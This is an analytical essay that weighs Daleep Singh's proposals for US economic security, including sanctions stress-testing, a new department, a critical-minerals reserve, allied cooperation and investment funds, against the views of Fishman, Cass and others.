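Singh wants simulations of retaliation to include many players and many rounds. Officials would estimate, for instance, how far the target's government could reduce the damage with spending or lower interest rates. They would then change the assumptions, such as how many allies take part, and run the simulation again. Singh wants the results given as ranges of probability because he thinks single estimates would be "close to useless".

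Singh wants officials to stress-test sanctions and controls regularly. He says the Federal Reserve already does this with its policy tools, reviewing them and testing how they would perform in different conditions. Officials would ask whether each tool is ready to use and where a rival has more leverage than the United States. Such a test in early 2025 would probably have flagged rare earths, since China refines about 90 per cent of them. But the danger was already visible, because China had banned exports of other metals to the United States only months before, and a better model helps only if the president wants to consult it.

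Singh would put this work in a new Department of Economic Security. In Marketplace's *The case for a U.S. Department of Economic Security*, a July 2025 radio interview, he complained that the tools are scattered across the Treasury, Commerce, State and the trade representative's office. Japan has had a cabinet-level post for economic security since 2021. The American department would employ enough economists, diplomats, lawyers and technology specialists to manage several crises at once. Singh has a good case for better resources at least, since he said the Treasury's sanctions office still used IT systems from the 1970s. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that building such capacity would take decades.

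A new department might also lead to more sanctions. Singh compares sanctions to a market in which both demand and supply have risen, with supply meaning the bureaucratic capacity to issue them. By that logic, more staff and better tools would increase their use further. His safeguard is that a cabinet-level body could weigh penalties against positive tools. That works only if Congress funds the positive tools, and reorganising the government doesn't require it to.

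### Would rivals or presidents comply?

Singh's most ambitious proposal is a kind of "Geneva Conventions" for economic force, modeled on the treaties that limit how armies treat civilians and prisoners. Governments would agree on principles such as exempting food, medicine and humanitarian goods, and not seizing private property without due process. As an example of the harm to avoid, he cites the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which caused terrible suffering and gave the regime material for propaganda. Allies would join first, then non-aligned countries and finally rivals.

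Singh concedes that China and Russia may be reluctant at first, but expects an agreement among democracies to put pressure on them. Such an agreement would do little to solve the collective action problem, because it would bind the countries that have least to fear from one another. It would still have some value, because allies also threaten one another economically. In January 2026 Trump threatened European allies with tariffs unless Denmark sold Greenland to the United States.

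Cheating on these limits would be easy. Singh says China also relies on informal pressure such as consumer boycotts, tourism restrictions and food safety rules, and Beijing can deny that it ordered a boycott. Governments also disagree about what counts as coercion. American Compass' *A Hard Break from China* (2023) recounts that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, complained of "economic coercion" in 2023 when China banned some uses of chips from the American company Micron. A Chinese spokesman used the same phrase for the American chip rule of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

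The 2025 truce suggests that a more modest agreement can hold. Without having to agree on principles, each side suspended specific measures until a fixed date in return for something it wanted, and could check whether the minerals or licences were arriving. But the truce depends on each side being able to hurt the other, so it is not a model for protecting a country like Lithuania.

Singh wants the government to announce a doctrine on when and why it uses economic weapons, but presidents may be as hard to bind as rivals. He told Marketplace that "doctrine isn't code for handcuffs" and that no president would agree to handcuffs. A non-binding doctrine is easier to adopt but also easier to ignore. The limits Singh mentioned, on targeting food and medicine, are already partly law.

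Fishman wants Congress to impose the constraints, by putting more sectors off limits unless it approves and by restricting sanctions on treaty allies. Doctrine did not restrain Trump, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. But China complains that Washington intends to replace them under a different law, The Express Tribune reports.

### Fishman's advice and Trump's theory

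Fishman, who directs the geoeconomics centre at the Council on Foreign Relations, shares Singh's concern for clear aims, allies and the dollar, but is more willing to fight. He would use only chokepoints that are near-monopolies, and only where the user suffers far less than the target. He also warns against tightening restrictions gradually, because the target adapts after each step. Singh puts more weight on keeping measures proportionate and adjustable. Officials could follow both men's advice by acting forcefully at the start and keeping a way to reverse the measure.

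They differ more over China. The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning it can answer any American measure with a stronger one, and that Washington should seek détente until it is less dependent. Fishman replies that the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are harder to replace than rare earths. He cites the 2018 export ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had to stop its main operations within weeks and survived only because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve. But ZTE was a single company, and the 2025 exchange, in which Washington gave way, is a better guide to a wider conflict. Fishman blames Washington's low tolerance for economic pain, which is close to Singh's reason for doubting that a knockout blow exists.

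Trump began with the opposite belief to Posen's. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, he thought the United States had escalation dominance over any country with which it ran a large trade deficit, because that country had more sales to lose. This reasoning leaves out the goods that each side cannot replace. It also overstates the importance of the American market, which takes only about 13 per cent of world imports by Fishman's figures. China's total exports reached a record in 2025 despite the tariffs.

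After the rare earth shortage, some of Trump's officials began quoting Deng Xiaoping's advice to "hide your strength, bide your time". Fishman says others, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, pushed for tighter chip controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting China "addicted" to American chips. The administration had a theory of leverage in early 2025 but has not settled on a doctrine since.

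### The case for a hard break

Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, and Gabriela Rodriguez reject the balance Singh wants. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, excerpted in American Compass' *Why Economic De-Risking Is Not Enough*, they argue that a free-market economy cannot safely integrate with a state-controlled one. Companies follow profit, and Beijing can decide what is profitable. It has made technology transfer a condition of entry for firms such as General Electric, and it pressed the National Basketball Association into silence on human rights. Restricting a short list of military technologies does nothing about this. American Compass argued in its longer paper that China's influence would stay corrosive "even were China to disarm tomorrow".

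The paper proposes banning Chinese companies from buying American ones, banning American investment and joint ventures in China, and ending China's normal tariff treatment. It would still allow basic trade in goods if the trade were balanced and critical supply chains were outside Beijing's control. American Compass has since called for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and in 2026 Cass urged Trump to refuse Chinese investment in the United States.

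This exposes a gap in Singh's test, which counts the cost of a restriction but not the harm from continued trade. It leaves out self-censorship by companies and the slow loss of suppliers that left American factories short of magnets in 2025. American Compass acknowledges that nearly all its measures would fail a conventional cost-benefit analysis, and that the break with China has to go furthest where it is most expensive. It accepts this because it puts economic sovereignty, a country's power to set the terms of its own market, ahead of efficiency, and estimates of lost output cannot settle that choice.

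The bigger difficulty with a hard break is timing. The very high tariffs of April 2025 briefly approximated one, and China's response disrupted American factories within weeks. Fishman says a rare earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production, and even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's optimistic estimate for breaking China's leverage is two years. Until other suppliers exist, a government that wanted a hard break would have to do much of what Singh recommends, restricting selectively while it builds capacity. Once that capacity exists, Singh would keep trading with China in most goods, whereas Cass and Rodriguez would cut far more ties.

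## Supply chains, allies and public investment

Singh begins his case for building new capacity with the size of China's. In April 2024 he told CSIS that China's share of world manufacturing had risen from 20 to 30 per cent in less than a decade, and that Beijing was putting more state money into factories to make up for a declining property sector. He said China's subsidies, in the form of cheap land, energy and credit, were three to nine times those of other industrial economies. By September he put the range at three to ten times.

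Singh attributed the April figure to "one recent study". The range and his claim that 99 per cent of listed Chinese companies receive direct subsidies both match a policy brief published that month by the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. The range is wide partly because much of the support never appears in a budget. To measure the subsidy in a cheap loan from a state bank, an economist has to guess what a private bank would have charged.

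Singh also pointed to falling prices, idle capacity and the largest share of loss-making industrial companies in 25 years. The losses are the best evidence, because an efficient company should make money even at low prices. Falling prices and idle factories could equally come from weak spending inside China, which Singh also wants Beijing to fix.

He considers this a security problem because cheap exports can bankrupt the new factories that the United States and its allies are paying for. The world would then depend even more on one supplier, which could threaten to stop selling.

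### Is there really too much?

Jason Bordoff, who hosts Columbia Energy Exchange and worked with Singh in the Obama administration, challenged the charge in March 2026. He said the world made less than a million tonnes of green hydrogen in a year and would need about 50 million by 2030 to meet climate goals. He asked how China could be overproducing something that the Biden administration wanted the world to use far more of.

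Singh replied that American officials had found China's planned output to be far above both Biden's own targets and independent forecasts of world demand. He didn't have the numbers in front of him. The comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because demand depends on price. If Chinese solar panels get cheaper, people will buy more than a forecast based on last year's price would suggest. And a country that exports a product makes more of it than it uses at home, as the United States does with soybeans.

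Singh says he would welcome Chinese dominance if it came from innovation. That is a reasonable view of fair competition, but it doesn't fit the security argument. A car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop whether or not its Chinese supplier was subsidised. The security risk depends on how quickly the buyer could find another source and how much harm it would suffer in the meantime. A cutoff of solar panels would do less immediate harm because, as Bordoff noted, existing panels keep producing electricity after China stops selling them.

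Singh and Datta (2024) report in *Reimagining the SPR* that China makes 98 per cent of the processed graphite used in battery anodes, and that a typical electric car battery contains more than 50 kilograms of it. In 2022, Chinese lockdowns and export restrictions more than doubled the price of graphite within a year. Carmakers have few substitutes, so they would be exposed to such disruptions even if China had never subsidised a graphite plant.

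### Invest, share and protect

Singh set out a three-part response at the Atlantic Council event in New York in September 2024. The United States and its partners would each invest in research, factories and workers. They would open their markets to one another if they followed the same rules, so that a country weak in shipbuilding or minerals could rely on a partner. Tariffs, which Singh called the "regrettable bit", would then stop Chinese exports from undercutting the new factories.

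The first of Biden's new tariffs took effect the next day. The US trade representative had set the rate at 100 per cent on Chinese electric cars, 50 per cent on solar cells and 25 per cent on steel, aluminium, electric car batteries and port cranes. The rate on semiconductors rose to 50 per cent in January 2025. These tariffs fit Singh's purpose much better than the older ones on bicycles and clothing, since most covered industries the government was also paying to expand. But they also made clean energy more expensive, which slowed the transition that much of the investment was meant to speed up.

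In practice, opening markets was the weakest part of the strategy. The Biden administration's main economic initiative in Asia, the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, offered no tariff cuts. Singh conceded in 2026 that the strategy had needed "a lot more allies and partners" than the administration brought in. Without their markets, an American factory has to recover its costs from American buyers alone, while a Chinese competitor can sell to most of the world.

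### What each investment tool would do

Singh and Arnab Datta, of the research organisation Employ America, proposed turning the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock, into a Strategic Resilience Reserve for many commodities. They argued that miners invest less than the country needs because producing too much in a bad year can bankrupt them, while producing too little in a good year only reduces their profit. As a result, small shortages cause large jumps in price.

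The reserve would hold some minerals physically, but it would also use put options, which give producers the right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose a mine needs $10,000 a tonne to cover its costs, and the reserve gives it an option at that price. If the market price falls to $6,000, the mine sells to the reserve and stays open. If the price rises to $15,000, the mine sells to manufacturers instead, which eases the shortage without the reserve releasing any of its stock.

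In the bad year the reserve pays $4,000 a tonne more than the mineral is worth. Singh and Datta would recover that money by taking a share of producers' profits in good years, and they think the reserve could pay for itself. That could work if prices go up and down, but if China keeps them low for a decade, there will be no good years and taxpayers will bear the loss.

A bridge loan would keep a producer in business through a slump. In New York, Singh gave the example of an Australian lithium company that is "illiquid but solvent", meaning it has run out of cash but its mine is still worth more than its debts. The loan would be non-recourse, so if the company failed, the government could take the mine but not pursue the owners for the rest of the debt.

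Singh and Datta describe how such a company can get into trouble. China heavily subsidised electric cars and lithium production under its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, and miners around the world expanded to supply the country. By 2019 Beijing had cut the subsidies sharply. Chinese buyers broke their contracts, the lithium price fell by 60 per cent, and Alita in Australia and Nemaska in Canada went bankrupt.

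A bridge loan might have saved the miners, since lithium prices reached a record in 2022. But prices then collapsed again, and a lender who had financed a new mine at the peak could have lost a lot of money. A mine's solvency depends on future prices, which Beijing partly determines. The 2019 slump began when China withdrew subsidies, so the miners' mistake was to depend on one customer. A second large buyer would have helped them more directly than a loan, and Singh and Datta do want the reserve to offer Canadian and Australian miners guaranteed demand.

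Singh wants the United States to use sovereign loan guarantees to help foreign governments borrow, especially in middle-income countries that pay high interest rates to private lenders. He sees the guarantees as a way to compete with China for countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, where he says the United States has a reputation for arriving with "a long checklist of requirements" while others bring "a blank checkbook". He told CSIS that guarantees cost taxpayers little. That is true as long as the borrowers repay, but a guarantee transfers the risk of default from the lender to the United States.

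Singh proposes a flexible investment fund, which he has called a sovereign wealth fund but now prefers to call a "strategic investment vehicle". It would buy stakes in projects that private investors avoid because they are expensive, risky and take more than a decade to pay off. Venture capitalists can make money faster in software, private equity firms want companies with steady cash flows, and banks rarely lend against unproven technology. Singh would use the fund for projects such as nuclear fusion, advanced geothermal energy and port cranes. The fund would also invest in Canadian and Finnish shipyards that build icebreakers, so that American shipbuilders could learn from them.

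### Why existing agencies don't fit

Singh told the Atlantic Council in January 2025 that most of the US agencies that lend and invest abroad weren't designed to make flexible, strategic investments. The Export-Import Bank exists to promote American exports, and a lithium mine in Australia might not involve any. The Millennium Challenge Corporation and USAID had to promote development in poor countries. Singh wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, created in 2022, could offer only loans and guarantees for narrowly defined projects.

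Singh's main complaint was about the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the government's largest overseas investor. The law largely kept it out of upper-middle-income and high-income countries, which he said ruled out 75 per cent of countries in Latin America and the Indo-Pacific. Australia is far above the income limit.

In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress allowed the DFC to make some investments in high-income countries and raised the ceiling on its total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion. This removes much of Singh's objection to the DFC, though he also suggests investing in projects inside the United States, which the DFC still cannot fund. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, leaving less money for aid even as funding for strategic investment grew.

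Singh said he was "kind of agnostic" about whether to reform the agencies or create new ones, but leaned towards new ones. His earlier work with Datta makes the case for reform look stronger. They found that the Defense Production Act already let the president buy minerals, promise to buy them and support mines in Canada and Australia. They also thought the Treasury could use its Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee purchases of commodities whose price swings cause currency crises, though that would greatly stretch the fund's purpose, which is to steady currencies.

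### The case for allies

Singh argues for working with allies partly because joint action is more effective. If only the United States puts a tariff on Chinese cars, China can sell them elsewhere, and other countries' carmakers lose business. A joint tariff closes more of the market and leaves fewer countries to reroute the cars through. On investment, allies contribute assets that American money can't quickly create, such as Australian mines and Finnish shipyards.

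Legitimacy matters because many governments haven't chosen a side. Singh said that six months after the invasion of Ukraine, two-thirds of the world's people lived in countries that had not joined the sanctions on Russia. Some of their governments told him the sanctions looked like the United States throwing its weight around. Singh thinks investment would win over such countries more easily than penalties.

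Singh also thinks governments have to build trust before they need it. In the year before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Europe settled a 17-year dispute over Boeing and Airbus, and the G7 agreed to give away a billion vaccine doses. Singh says this cooperation allowed the G7 to freeze Russia's reserves within 48 hours. This is plausible, but an invasion in Europe gave those governments a much stronger reason to act together than cheap Chinese cars do. In March 2026 Singh said he was "shocked" that no country had retaliated against China over the previous year as it redirected exports from the United States to other markets. Cheap imports hurt manufacturers but help the people who buy them, so allies may not want to adopt the tariffs Singh favors.

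The United States has also been an unreliable partner. In January 2025, while Singh was still in the White House, Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. Singh later wrote that the decision put domestic ownership ahead of a partnership with a trusted ally that could have made the industry more resilient. Nippon Steel wanted to invest its own money in an American industry that Singh says Chinese overcapacity has damaged, which is close to what his plan asks allies to do.

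Singh's criticism of Biden's decision holds up well. The best argument for the decision is that a foreign owner might close American mills in a downturn, but the government could have dealt with that risk by attaching conditions to the purchase. Trump did so in June 2025, when he let the purchase go ahead in return for a "golden share" that allows the government to veto some of the company's decisions.

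### What the United States has adopted

The reserve has come closest to becoming law in the form Singh proposed. In January 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the SECURE Minerals Act, which would create a Strategic Resilience Reserve run by an independent government corporation. Employ America's *Celebrating the Introduction of the SECURE Act* says the organisation first proposed the reserve with Singh in February 2024. Axios' *Bipartisan plan aims to create U.S. reserve for critical minerals* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted a minerals reserve similar to the petroleum reserve.

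In February, the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion critical minerals stockpile, without waiting for the bill (Senator Todd Young's office, *Young, Shaheen Statement on Trump Administration's Critical Minerals Stockpile Announcement*, 2026). The Export-Import Bank finances it, and commodity traders buy the minerals. Employ America's *Celebrating the Trump Administration's Progress on Critical Minerals Market Resilience* says the structure closely resembles a proposal the organisation published in April 2024, but doesn't credit Singh. When Bordoff asked Singh about the stockpile, he said he had not studied it. Project Vault weakens his claim that the bank's export mandate makes it unsuitable, since the administration found a way to use the bank for this kind of project.

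Singh has praised the government's 2025 deal with the rare earth producer MP Materials. The company received a cheap loan, an equity investment and a ten-year purchase agreement with a minimum price, which addressed both its financing and its lack of reliable customers. But Singh worried that the government would create a single national champion. He wanted dozens of such deals, and by March 2026 he thought the number had reached double digits.

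Cooperation with allies has also grown. The United States and Australia signed a minerals agreement in October 2025, as Gilbert + Tobin's *From policy to partnership* recounts. In December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. Early in 2026 the administration added FORGE, under which Japan, Australia and Britain agreed to coordinate investment in minerals. Australia has also set aside A$1.2 billion for its own minerals reserve, due to open in the second half of 2026, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve*.

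All of these resemble what Singh recommends, but governments had their own reasons to act after China restricted rare earths in 2025. Pax Silica and FORGE are agreements to cooperate, and neither gives the United States the investment fund Singh wants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sovereign Funds and American Investment Strategy* argues for such a fund and quotes Singh in support. In July 2026, The National Interest's *How to Get the Other Half of US Economic Statecraft Right* argued that the country still needed a positive toolkit to go with its restrictions.

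### Money, Congress and bad projects

The SECURE Minerals Act would provide $2.5 billion, which is a large sum in a small market such as rare earths but would not go far in copper or lithium, let alone in semiconductors or shipbuilding. Singh admits that the government has little money to spare, and he hopes to stretch it by working with allies and development banks. He told CSIS that, under one Biden proposal, each dollar the United States pledged to the World Bank would produce $50 of new lending. But the World Bank lends for development, so this money would not necessarily go to the minerals or factories that the United States most needs.

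Singh would pay for the investment fund by selling some of what the government already owns. He lists federal land, mineral and broadcasting rights, 8,000 tonnes of gold and more than $200 billion in the Exchange Stabilization Fund. He compares the country to a family with a large mortgage that should still invest its retirement savings well. The comparison leaves out that the family could pay off some of the mortgage instead. Selling gold to buy a share in a fusion company replaces a safe asset with a very risky one, and the government would still have its debts if the company failed.

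Congress has been slow to help. An earlier version of the minerals bill, introduced in December 2024, stalled in committee, according to Mondaq's *Bipartisan Legislation Seeks $2.5 Billion Strategic Minerals Reserve to Counter China*. The House passed a bipartisan minerals bill in June 2026, but *House passes bill to ease China's chokehold on critical minerals supply* (Merino, 2026) describes its aim as better international coordination. Both parties seem to agree on the problem but find it easier to approve coordination than a new investor with its own money.

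Singh wants the fund to have some protection from politics because he doubts that Congress will often pass laws as large as Biden's. But he also wants it to be democratically accountable, and Congress would have to create it. The Trump administration has avoided going to Congress by using existing powers, and Singh isn't sure that all of its deals are legal. He fears that a scandal could discredit industrial policy for another 40 years.

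The risk of backing poor projects is at least as serious. Singh concedes that industrial policy has produced "more cautionary tales than success stories". He would require officials to say publicly what each project is for, which market failure it corrects, why they chose a particular tool, such as a loan or a price floor, how they will preserve competition and when the support will end. Milestones and the right to take money back would protect taxpayers.

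These are sensible rules, but the last one is hard to apply to minerals. The government can withdraw a price floor only when the mine can survive at market prices, which may never happen if China keeps selling below cost. *Young, Shaheen Tout Endorsements for the SECURE Minerals Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, includes a statement from Jervois, which spent more than $150 million building the only cobalt mine in the United States and has never operated it. Jervois blames Chinese manipulation. If it is right, the mine is a good candidate for support, but a company with a badly planned mine would also have an incentive to blame China.

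Companies that stand to gain will also lobby for support, and Singh's employer may be among them. He said in March 2026 that PGIM was considering a fund for economic security investments, which could profit from the price floors and guarantees he recommends. This is a good reason to publish the terms of each deal, though it doesn't make his recommendations wrong. Private investors also need to know the level of a price floor before they can rely on it. Employ America, which welcomed Project Vault, complained that the administration had disclosed little about the prices at which it would intervene or how it chose its trading partners.
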